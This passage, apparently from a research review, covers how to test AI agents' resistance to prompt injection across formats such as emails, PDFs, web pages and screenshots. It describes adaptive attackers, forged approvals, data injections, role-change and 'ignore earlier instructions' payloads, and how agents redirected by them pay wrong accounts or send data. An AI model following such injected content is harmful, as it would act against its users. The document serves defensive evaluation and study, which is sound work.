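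The supervised results look better partly because those agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of these tasks before training, but only 15% to 16% after supervised training on either of the older collections.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's additional attacks were mostly repeats. Both older generators get some encouragement to vary their output, but RL-Hammer's check compares wording, and its developers had found that the generator could pass it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the same weakness in most measures of attack diversity and proposes counting the distinct ways an attacker can build a successful injection.

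To measure repetition by technique, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the explanations into vectors and looked for a small set of recurring techniques that could rebuild them:

X ≈ DΓ

Each column of X is one explanation, each column of D is a technique, and Γ holds the weights for combining the techniques. The method keeps most weights at zero, so it describes each attack with only a few techniques. For a new attack, it finds the closest combination of known techniques, and a language model then grades how completely they account for the attack. The grade becomes a score from 0 to 1. A new attack that scores near 1 repeats known techniques, even if its wording is new.

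The researchers also scored one of the three test attacks against each collection. Here a high score is better, because it means the collection already covers the techniques that the model will face. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's generator, which receives an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models.

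PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, at 8,299 and 2,112 attacks, and they gave the lowest ASR in all four rows. So a large collection does no harm if it keeps adding techniques. The evidence only suggests that coverage caused the improvement, because the collections also differed in size and sampling.

None of these measures counts formats. The explanations leave out task details, so the same trick in an email and in a PDF would probably count as a duplicate. A collection could cover many techniques but put them all in the same kind of tool output. A developer making a claim about formats needs to know how many techniques the training covered in each one.

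### Whether resistance carries over to new formats

In the most direct test so far, Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) trained a model on text attacks and then attacked it with images. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 19,157 examples, each with a trusted request and untrusted text containing an injection. They compared it with a version trained with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that also used only text. The image attack was the adaptive one from *Repeat-After-Me*.

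| Measure | No resistance training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, extracting private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ASR, calling a tool in a simulated scenario | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| ASR, OpenClaw agent | 80% | 92% | 0% |
| Benign utility on document images | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

SecPO's resistance carried over completely to images, with almost no loss in ordinary reading, while Meta-SecAlign's hardly carried over. Knowing that a model's resistance training contained no images is therefore not enough to predict its image ASR.

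Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both teach the model to prefer the answer it would have given without the injection. Meta-SecAlign trains on attacks from fixed templates, while SecPO trains on stronger ones, because an automated attacker had 240 attempts to improve each attack. Meta-SecAlign also holds the model close to its original behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour that needs to change, while SecPO does this on clean inputs. Each of SecPO's two changes lowered ASR in text. On one adaptive test, training on the stronger attacks cut Qwen's rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and making both changes cut it to 13.3%. The image test compared only the complete methods, so either change could be responsible for the transfer.

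SecPO may have taught the model to ignore instructions in any message labelled as untrusted, whatever the message contains. The label alone can't be enough, since Meta-SecAlign uses the same one. A tester could show the SecPO model the same images with and without the label. If ASR rose sharply without the label, the protection would depend on software labelling every file correctly.

Weaker resistance training may teach shortcuts that fail in a new format. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests models trained this way for reliance on an injection's position, on trigger words and on topic. Meta-SecAlign's training attacks come from templates, as *LocalAlign* (2026) notes, and always sit at the beginning or end of the untrusted text. An injected note halfway through an invoice record is therefore unfamiliar in both position and format. SecPO's training attacks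 were in the same two positions, yet on a benchmark of 1,838 agent cases with varied placements, its ASR was 7.6%, against 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. SecPO's stronger training attacks or different training objective may have made such shortcuts less useful. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of environment, so a low average could still hide one weak format.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues excluded one dataset from each area, such as web search, from the resistance training, along with everything involving coding agents. They also trained on the weaker half of the attacks and tested on the stronger half. The model's resistance on the held-out material rose above 50% during training and reached 89% on the best test. Coding was a new setting, but source files and terminal output are still text, and a new web-search dataset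 presents new tasks in a familiar format. The results are therefore good evidence that resistance transfers between tasks, but much weaker evidence that it transfers from emails to page images. OpenAI's attacker was also trained less on images than on text, which is a reason to measure image resistance separately.

A model trained to resist injected commands may still believe false data, whatever its format. Many of the 140 attacks that still succeeded against SecPO on the agent benchmark presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Chen and colleagues expect future attackers to plant misleading information without any command, such as a false bug report. The training examples taught the model to ignore inserted instructions, which helps little when the agent has to decide whether an approval is real.

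### Leaving one format out of training

To settle how much training explains, researchers would need to train matched models that differ only in their exposure to one format:

1. Choose the format to leave out, and define it by what the model receives. Removing PDFs would achieve little if the model still trained on plain text that looks just like the text extracted from them.
2. Train eight versions of a small model, one for each combination of including or leaving out the format in pretraining, in learning to obey and in learning to resist.
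3. Wherever a version leaves the format out, give it the same content in another format. Every version then sees the same facts, instructions and attacks, and gets the same amount of training.
4. Attack all eight versions in the chosen format and in a comparison format that they all trained on. Use matched payloads, and test instruction injection and data injection separately.
5. Measure benign utility and obedience to permitted instructions in both formats.
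6. Repeat the training from several random starting points, since two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

The comparison format helps detect changes that aren't specific to the chosen format. Suppose the chosen format is HTML, and two versions of a model differ only in whether they learned to obey instructions in HTML. The ASRs below are invented.

| Learning to obey | ASR in HTML | ASR in plain text |
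|---|---|---|
| Includes HTML | 30% | 32% |
| Leaves out HTML | 12% | 30% |

Leaving out HTML lowered ASR by 18 points in HTML and by two points in plain text. The effect specific to HTML is the difference between those changes:

(12 − 30) − (30 − 32) = −16 points

In this example, learning to obey instructions in HTML makes attacks in that format more successful. The same calculation for resistance training should be positive if resistance is tied to the format, and close to zero if it carries over to other formats, as SecPO's did. If the gap between HTML and plain text stayed the same in all eight versions, training on the format would not be its cause, and the structure or the conversion would be more likely causes.

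Pretraining is expensive, and nobody can remove a format from a model that has already seen it. Researchers could instead invent a notation for records, with its own delimiters, that no existing model has encountered. They could then train copies of one released model, each with a different kind of exposure to the notation. The results would apply best to other text formats, because an invented notation can't stand in for screenshots and a model may handle it by analogy with JSON.

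Testing resistance alone takes much less compute. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight GPUs, using attacks they had already generated for a smaller model. With runs that short, a developer could train one copy on attacks in every format and another on attacks in every format except PDF, to test whether resistance learned from other formats carries over to PDFs.

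## Choosing the formats and attacks to test

A test covers only a sample of the files and attacks that an agent could meet. If the sample contains no scanned PDFs, a low ASR is no evidence about scanned PDFs, even if it comes from thousands of cases. To build a sample, a tester lists the agent's input paths, groups similar ones, pairs each group with different kinds of attack, and decides which combinations to leave out.

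### Listing and grouping the input paths

The list of formats should come from the deployed software as well as its documentation, because converters often have fallbacks. An invoice agent may extract the text of most PDFs but send page images when a scanned PDF has no text. To find fallbacks, a tester can read the conversion code, give the agent unusual files (scanned, damaged or very long) and save the request that reaches the model.

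Fallbacks matter more than their share of ordinary traffic suggests, because whoever writes the file can often determine which one runs. For example, a supplier can move the payload to a different input path by sending a scan instead of a text PDF.

The table shows part of the list for an invented invoice agent.

| Input path | Representation | Modality | Who can write to it | Trusted fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
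| Accounting record | JSON | Text | Supplier, in the note | Record ID, approval |
| Email | JSON | Text | Anyone | Message ID, sender |
| PDF with text | Extracted text | Text | Supplier | None |
| Scanned PDF (fallback) | Page images | Image | Supplier | None |
| Web page | Accessibility tree | Text | Supplier, reviewers | Element references |
| Web page (fallback) | Screenshot | Image | Supplier, reviewers | None |

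The tester can group paths that match in the last four columns, then test one path in each group thoroughly and the others with a few cases each. Email and accounting records both arrive as JSON, but they belong in separate groups because anyone can send an email, and only accounting records have an approval that an attacker could forge. Grouping assumes that the paths behave alike, so the tester should split a group if one of the lightly tested paths gives a clearly different ASR.

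### Combining paths with attacks

Each group needs both instruction injection and data injection, several attack objectives, and payloads in several places, such as the start, middle and end of a document. The payloads should also use different persuasion techniques.

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies payloads only by this last property, not by how they arrive or what the attacker wants. Its six classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason it gives for complying, the situation or role it describes, and the form of the response. A payload with a forged source could arrive by email or PDF and ask for a payment or a password, so a tester can vary these properties separately.

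Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of this range, and that people in an open competition favoured kinds of attack that the benchmarks undersample. A tester who takes every payload from one popular benchmark would therefore miss the same kinds of attack in every format.

### When the full grid is too large

Every new factor multiplies the number of test cases. One way to limit them is pairwise coverage, in which every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. The tests then pair every path with every objective, and every objective with every payload style, but they don't include every combination of all three.

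Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that depends on three factors. For example, an agent might pay the wrong account only when a forged approval appears in a page image. The sample might include page images with payment objectives, page images with forged approvals, and forged approvals with payment objectives, but never all three together. Testers should add the most dangerous three-way combinations by hand.

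Pairwise coverage is better for finding failures than for measuring rates, since each pair may be tested only once. After covering the pairs, a tester should assign the remaining test cases to paths that the agent uses often or that can lead to dangerous actions. Even a rarely used path should get many cases if the agent can send money after reading from it.

The mix of formats in the test set affects the overall average. Suppose 80% of what an agent reads is email, with an ASR of 2%, and the rest is screenshots, with an ASR of 10%. If half the test cases are screenshots, the unweighted ASR is 6%, but weighting by ordinary use gives 3.6%. Neither average gives the success rate of an attacker who knows that screenshots are more vulnerable and uses only those, so the rates for each path matter more than the average.

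### Giving attackers equal budgets

An adaptive attacker with more attempts will usually succeed more often, whatever the format. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University released BrowseSafe++, a benchmark of web injections, along with an automated attacker that revises them. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the original injections succeeded on 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. Revising them raised that rate to 78.9% within eight attempts and 93.6% within 64. A tester who allowed 64 attempts on web pages and eight on PDFs could therefore measure a gap of about 15 percentage points even if both formats were equally vulnerable.

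Repeating an attack can also raise its success rate. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate across five objectives rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also developed new attacks against the same model. Their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

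An equal budget therefore covers several things:

- the number of attempts, including repeats of an unchanged payload;
- the feedback after each attempt;
- the hours that human attackers spend;
- the quality of the starting payloads;
- the freedom to adapt to the format, such as changing type size in an image or delimiters in JSON.

Image attempts can cost more than text attempts, so the same budget may buy fewer of them. The tester has to decide whether to give each format the same number of attempts or the same budget, and report which they chose.

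If testers tune payloads as text and then copy them into images, the payloads are not adapted to images. The results can then greatly understate the risk from images, as they did in the document test in *Render Before Reading*. Testers can reduce this bias by tuning payloads separately in each format, pooling the successful ones, and replaying them all in every format.

The order of testing also matters, because people who attack emails for a week and then move on to PDFs bring what they learned from emails. So different attackers should start with different formats.

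### One format in depth: LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers can learn by concentrating on one format. It describes a public competition in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025, making 461,640 submissions with 208,095 distinct payloads.

Each participant wrote the subject and body of an email. The attack succeeded if the assistant read the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. In one setting, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

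The organisers varied the number of emails in the model's input, the position of the attacker's email, how the assistant retrieved emails, the model and the defence. They tested 64 combinations. They kept the objectives narrow because more objectives would have left fewer attacks for each combination.

So many attacks on one format made it possible to see where they failed. The table follows the submissions in the main phase, using Abdelnabi and colleagues' rounded counts.

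| Stage | Not flagged by a detector | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Address and message both correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

The flagged attacks were almost five times as likely to make the assistant call the tool, so attackers apparently had to trade persuasiveness against the risk of detection. A small test, or one that ran only the detector or only the model, could easily miss this tradeoff.

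Raw ASR can also be misleading when attackers choose where to spend their time, as they did in the competition. Teams often made hundreds of attempts on one combination, then reused the successful attacks on others. The later combinations would then have a higher ASR even if they were no easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of attempting teams that eventually solved each combination, counting each team once.

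Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The counts varied widely because a few teams needed far more attempts than the rest.

An email-only test of this kind can support claims about which models and defences better resist emailed requests to send a message, and how much effort attackers need. It can also show how the position of an email affects success. It can't establish an attack success rate for PDFs or screenshots, or for payments, and it doesn't measure data injection.

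In later experiments, attacks from the competition also worked in other text tasks. They succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o in the original email task and 37% of the time when GPT-4o was working as a data-processing agent and read the emails from a JSON file. When a language model rewrote successful attacks for other objectives, they succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file and 45% at deleting calendar events. These results don't show whether the attacks would work in images.

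Testing more payloads on fewer tasks can also expose weaknesses that a broader benchmark misses. GPT-5 had an ASR of at most 0.2% on the agent benchmarks that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, but 22.8% on attacks from the competition. Those benchmarks cover more tasks but use far fewer payloads, many of them from fixed templates.

### Many kinds of web page: BrowseSafe++

BrowseSafe++ has much more variety within one format. It contains 38,675 web pages, each in two versions, one with an injection and one without. Chen and colleagues took 32,187 of the injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest from an earlier benchmark. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged.

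The pages come from 12 kinds of website, and the injections cover 24 attack types and 18 placements. Every page is available in four views: HTML, Markdown (a simple text notation for headings and links), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

The benchmark's mix of attacks and placements is very uneven. Four attack types make up 71% of the injections: changing the model's role, leading it through several stages, offering it tools, and telling it to ignore earlier instructions. Only 212 injections (0.5%) forge delimiters, so the benchmark contains little of the structural forgery that data injection relies on. Three placements (ordinary paragraphs, users' posts and the text of shared documents) account for 76% of pages, while only 100 pages have the injection in a table cell. This mix is reasonable for estimating performance on the kinds of attack that this agent met most often, but a high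 overall score could hide failure on a rare kind.

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on 9,175 of the pairs. The table gives some of the F1 scores, out of 100. BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two small detectors, one for the text views and one for screenshots, both trained on other pairs from the benchmark. The other rows show general models that the researchers prompted to detect injections.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
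|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 |

Scores on text would not have predicted the scores on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano was 5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on accessibility trees but 41 points behind on screenshots. It also did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on HTML but far worse on screenshots.

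The effect of the view also depended on the attack type. In Markdown, the share of attacks detected fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for role changes, offers of tools and attempts to override preferences, but by only four points for instructions to ignore what came before. A tester who compared views using only that last type would have concluded that Markdown barely reduced detection. This is a good reason to test every combination of view and attack type.

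The benchmark provides much less evidence about language. English injections appear on 89% of the attacked pages, and the injection shares no language with the page in about a quarter of pairs. Chen and colleagues do not report detector scores by language. The test pairs include 314 with Spanish injections, which is enough for a rough estimate, but only 17 with Japanese and four with Hindi. The Spanish pages may also differ from the English ones in topic and attack type, so a tester would need to translate the same injections and pages to isolate the effect of language.

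The benchmark also can't show how often conversion removes an injection, because the researchers required each injection to appear in all four views and moved any that didn't. They discarded pairs that still failed this or a related check after three attempts, which removed 30% of the pages from production websites at that step. Of the remaining injections, 246 are labeled as being in HTML comments, which a screenshot would not normally show, so a tester should check those pages before using them to compare views.

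Detector scores are also a poor substitute for testing attacks on an agent. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models the user's task and found 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the injection when asked only to detect it.

### Keeping some formats unseen

To claim that a defence works on new formats, a developer needs to test it on at least one format that nobody used to develop or adjust it. The developer should choose this format in advance and test the defence on it once, at the end. The attacker should still have its full budget in this test, because a real attacker would adapt to the new format. If the developer changes the defence after seeing the result, the next test needs a different unseen format.

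The unseen format should also reach the model in a different representation from the formats used in development. Holding out email while developing on accounting records may test little if both arrive as JSON. Ideally, the developer would hold out one similar format, such as calendar entries in JSON, and one very different format, such as page images. If the defence worked on the first but failed on the second, that would suggest it transfers only between similar representations.

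Holding out user tasks tests whether attacks transfer to new tasks, but not whether they transfer to new input formats. CAISI's red teamers developed their attacks on some tasks and measured the 81% success rate on others. The attacks also worked in three other simulated work settings, but all the tasks came from AgentDojo, whose tools return text.

Attackers change their methods over time, so a developer can also hold out recent attacks. By the end of 2025, Chen and colleagues had seen 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal on real websites. Another 133 had appeared by 21 September 2026.

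*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) shows that a near-perfect detection score can fail to carry over to other settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang trained simple classifiers to detect injections from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it processed recorded web tasks. They planted the injections in a visible banner on the screenshot, in the accessibility tree or in a tool's response. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attacked step higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

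| Training injections | Test injections | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible banner | Visible banner | 0.998 | 0.991–1.000 |
| Accessibility tree | Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 0.600–0.818 |
| Accessibility tree and tool response | Visible banner | 0.512 | 0.399–0.618 |
| Visible banner and tool response | Accessibility tree | 0.592 | 0.478–0.717 |
| Visible banner and accessibility tree | Tool response | 0.752 | 0.616–0.887 |

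The detector trained on text did no better than guessing on visible banners, although a detector trained on banners found them almost perfectly. Transfer in the other direction is harder to judge because the AUC for the accessibility tree was low (0.592), but even the detector trained on the tree reached only 0.705, and the intervals overlap.

Li and colleagues also tested what the banner detector had learned. They replaced the malicious words with scrambled letters in the same place, font and colour. The detector separated these scrambled banners from clean pages as well as it had separated malicious ones, with an AUC of 0.998. Its AUC for telling malicious banners from scrambled ones was only 0.489. It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from those with ordinary harmless instructions, with an AUC of 0.718, so it may have learned something about the meaning of the text. But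 most of the headline score could come from detecting that a banner with text was present.

The text injections had a similar problem. Adding one made the input longer than the clean version of the same step, and a classifier that used only length and the step's position in the task perfectly separated the injected inputs from the clean ones. A sample for testing detectors therefore needs both clean pages and pages with harmless additions that match the attacks in length and appearance.

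The study is small, with one main model and 20 test tasks, and it measured whether an injection was present rather than whether it succeeded. It still shows that a detector that scores well on one kind of injection may not work on another.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance supports parts of this procedure, but most of it concerns tests of models rather than attacks on agents. The main international document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes those of the US and UK. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, specify what they exclude, use diverse test items, and choose enough items, within their budget, to detect the differences that matter. It excludes red teaming and tests of agents, but notes that many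 of its practices also apply to agents.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces that guidance and states that the network will next focus particularly on agents. It also summarises advice from France's institute on testing with limited resources, which is to identify the decision the test will inform, then run light tests to see where deeper ones are worthwhile. For example, a company deciding whether its agent may pay invoices from PDFs should devote most of its test cases to PDFs and payments.

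A pilot can also show which factor needs more cases. NIST has published statistical methods that estimate performance beyond the tested items and separate the sources of variation in the results. If results vary more between objectives than between wordings, adding objectives will help more than adding wordings.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with limited time should therefore develop some payloads against the most resistant model available.

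### A plan with 1,000 cases, and one with 400

Suppose a company wants to test its invoice agent on five formats: structured records, web pages, emails, PDFs and screenshots. It tests each in two representations, such as extracted text and page images for PDFs, or the image and machine-recognised text for screenshots. It uses both attack classes, ten objectives that either class could achieve, and five styles of payload:

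5 formats × 2 representations × 2 attack classes × 10 objectives × 5 payloads = 1,000 cases

Pairwise coverage would need only 100 cases. Pairing each of the ten input paths with each of the ten objectives takes at least 100, and a tester can arrange the attack classes and payload styles so that the same cases cover all the other pairs. But each path would have only ten cases, far too few to estimate its ASR.

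A 400-case version could keep every path, attack class and objective, and use two of the five payload styles each time:

5 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 2 = 400 cases

| | 1,000 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per format | 200 | 80 |
| Cases per input path | 100 | 40 |
| Cases per path and attack class | 50 | 20 |
| Cases per format and objective | 20 | 8 |
| 95% upper limit on ASR if every attack on one path with one attack class fails | 5.8% | 13.9% |
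| 95% margin on the difference between two formats, if both ASRs are near 10% | ±5.9 points | ±9.3 points |

The last two rows treat the cases as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the cases reuse the same ten objectives.

The smaller plan can still detect a large difference between formats, but an eight-point gap that would be clear in the full plan could be due to chance in the smaller one. It also gives much weaker evidence that a path is safe. If all 20 data injections in page images fail, the true ASR could still be more than one in ten.

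The company also has to choose which payloads to drop. It could use the same two styles for each objective in every format. This is better for explaining differences between formats, because every format gets the same payloads, but it leaves 60% of the payloads untested. Rotating the styles so that every payload appears in two formats is better for finding failures. However, any two formats would then share only a quarter of their payloads, so a difference in their results could come from the payloads rather than the formats.

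Scores from the two plans aren't comparable if an objective counts as achieved when any payload works. If each payload has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, at least one of five will succeed 41% of the time, but at least one of two only 19% of the time. The same agent would look about twice as safe in the smaller plan. The company should compare average success per payload, or count only the same two styles in both plans.

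The smaller plan leaves more runs for each case. With 10,000 agent runs, the company could make ten attempts at each of 1,000 cases or 25 at each of 400. Testing 1,000 cases is probably better if the company mainly wants to know which paths have a weakness. If it already knows which paths matter and expects persistent attackers, the smaller plan would be a more realistic test.

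## Turning the results into a claim about robustness

The same test results can support very different claims about robustness. In an invented example, a company tests one input path for each of five formats. It runs 200 attacks on each path, 20 for each of ten objectives, half of them instruction injections and half data injections.

| Format | Successes, out of 200 | ASR | Share of what the agent reads |
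|---|---|---|---|
| JSON record | 2 | 1% | 50% |
| Web page | 4 | 2% | 25% |
| Email | 2 | 1% | 15% |
| PDF | 6 | 3% | 8% |
| Screenshot | 40 | 20% | 2% |

### Averages and the worst format

The company could publish any of four figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | Mean of the five rates | How often would an attack succeed if the attacker picked one of these formats at random? |
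| 1.8% | Mean weighted by use | How often would attacks succeed if they were spread across formats in the same proportions as ordinary content? |
| 20% | Highest rate | How often would an attack succeed if the attacker knew the weakest format and could use it? |
| 1.75% | Mean without screenshots | How often would an attack succeed if the attacker picked one of the other four formats at random? |

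The weighted mean is 0.5 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.08 × 3% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.79%. This is a reasonable estimate of the ASR for crude injections scattered across the web and people's inboxes. However, doubling the ASR for screenshots to 40% would raise the weighted mean only to 2.19%.

The unweighted mean depends on how the tester divides the formats. Adding a sixth format in which every attack failed would lower it from 5.4% to 4.5%, although the agent would be no safer.

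For a targeted attack, the worst format matters most, as long as the attacker can get a payload into it. The 20% success rate for screenshots doesn't apply to a supplier who can only send emails. That rate is also an average over data and instruction injections. If 31 of the 40 successes were data injections, the rates were 31% for data injection and 9% for instruction injection, and an attacker could also choose between the two types.

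The highest of several measured rates tends to overstate that format's true rate, because chance helps decide which format comes out worst. If all five formats had a true ASR of 2%, the highest measured rate would average about 3.2%. Chance can't explain a rate as high as 20%, but if the worst format's rate is only slightly higher than the others, the tester should measure it again with new attacks.

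Averages over attack objectives can similarly hide differences in harm. When CAISI tested five objectives on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script had both a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten attempts with a 20% chance each, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

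Real attempts are not independent, partly because some cases are much easier than others. An attacker who fails nine times has probably met a hard case, so the tenth attempt has less than a 20% chance. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting the chance of success vary between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). The chance that all N attempts on a case fail is then

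β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The table applies this to cases with the same average ASR for one attempt.

| How the chance of success varies between cases | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every case | 20% | 89% |
| Some variation (α = 1, β = 4) | 20% | 71% |
| Strong variation (α = 0.2, β = 0.8) | 20% | 46% |
| Certain in a fifth of cases, impossible in the rest | 20% | 20% |

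Published results also show repeated attempts succeeding less often than they would if they were independent. In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised the average ASR from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to almost exactly 100%. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues recorded an average of more than 550 attempts for each combination of model and scenario. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% per attempt, that many independent attempts would have broken it in over 90% of scenarios, but participants broke it in 35%. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which may account for some of the shortfall.

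The ranking of two formats can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attacks on format A always work in a fifth of cases and never in the rest, while each attack on format B has a 5% chance of working in every case. After one attempt, A's success rate is four times B's, but B's chance of at least one success passes A's at the fifth attempt and reaches 40% by the tenth. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was weaker on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

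Attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. The table shows two models from the adaptive BrowseSafe++ tests by Chen and colleagues. Its third column shows what 64 independent attempts at the original rate would have achieved.

| Model | Original injection | If independent | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
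| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |

The formula's estimate is far too low for GPT-5.5 and far too high for Sonnet 5. The static test also ranks the two models in the wrong order, since Sonnet 5 followed the original injections about four times as often as GPT-5.5 but was much harder to break with revised ones.

An attacker's chance of succeeding over repeated attempts also depends on whether the prompt changes each time. For a small open-weight model that obeyed roughly half of the injected commands, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 99.6% with varied prompts and 93.6% with the same prompt resent.

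A tester who wants the ASR after ten attempts should therefore make ten attempts on each case. For budgets too large to test, Feng and colleagues extrapolate from n attempts to a larger number N:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

They estimate α from the number of successes in each case. Using 100 attempts to predict the ASR after 1,000, they were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They tested this on jailbreaks. The formula assumes that attempts on the same case are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

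### An interval for one format

Even for single attempts, 200 attacks only give an estimate of the ASR. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for the JSON records gives −0.4% to 2.4%. A negative success rate is impossible, and if no attacks succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the ASR is certain to be 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that these intervals are usually too narrow for small tests, and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for success-or-failure results.

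For k successes in n attacks, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the screenshots, p = 0.2 and n = 200:

1. z²/2n is 0.0096, so the first two terms add up to 0.2096.
2. The square root is 0.0287, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0563.
3. Dividing both by 1.0192 gives 0.2057 ± 0.0552, or 15.0% to 26.1%.

The same calculation gives 0.3% to 3.6% for JSON and email, 0.8% to 5.0% for web pages, and 1.4% to 6.4% for PDFs. Screenshots clearly differ from the other four formats, but the test can't reliably rank those four.

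If no attack succeeds, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 40 attacks, this is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%, which is the figure *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives. For 200 attacks it is 1.9%, and it falls below 1% after 381 attacks without a success. The slightly lower limits in the 1,000-case and 400-case plans are one-sided, so they allow a 5% chance of error at the upper end alone. The one-sided limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 7.2% for 40 attacks.

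An upper bound on the attack success rate only covers attacks like those in the test. In *DefenseComposer*, none of 240 fixed attacks succeeded against an agent with four defences, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%. When the researchers wrote attacks for that combination of defences, eight out of 100 succeeded. The 1.6% bound was still correct for the fixed attacks.

### Attacks that share an objective or payload

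The Wilson interval assumes that the 200 attacks are independent. In the example they share ten objectives, and if the agent never changes bank details for anyone, all 20 attacks with that objective fail. The company learns little more from those 20 failures than it would from one or two. Attacks that reuse a payload have the same problem.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adjusts for this with a clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of related results, here the 20 attacks with the same objective. Suppose the 40 successes in screenshots are split across the ten objectives as 15, 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

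1. Subtract the average of four from each count, which leaves 11, 6, 2, 0, −2, −3, −3, −3, −4 and −4.
2. Square these differences and add them up, which gives 224.
3. Take the square root and divide by the 200 attacks. The clustered standard error is about 7.5 percentage points.

The ordinary standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The clustered standard error is √7 times as large, so the 200 attacks carry about as much information as 200/7, or 29, independent ones. Using 29 instead of 200 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 15–26% to about 9–38%.

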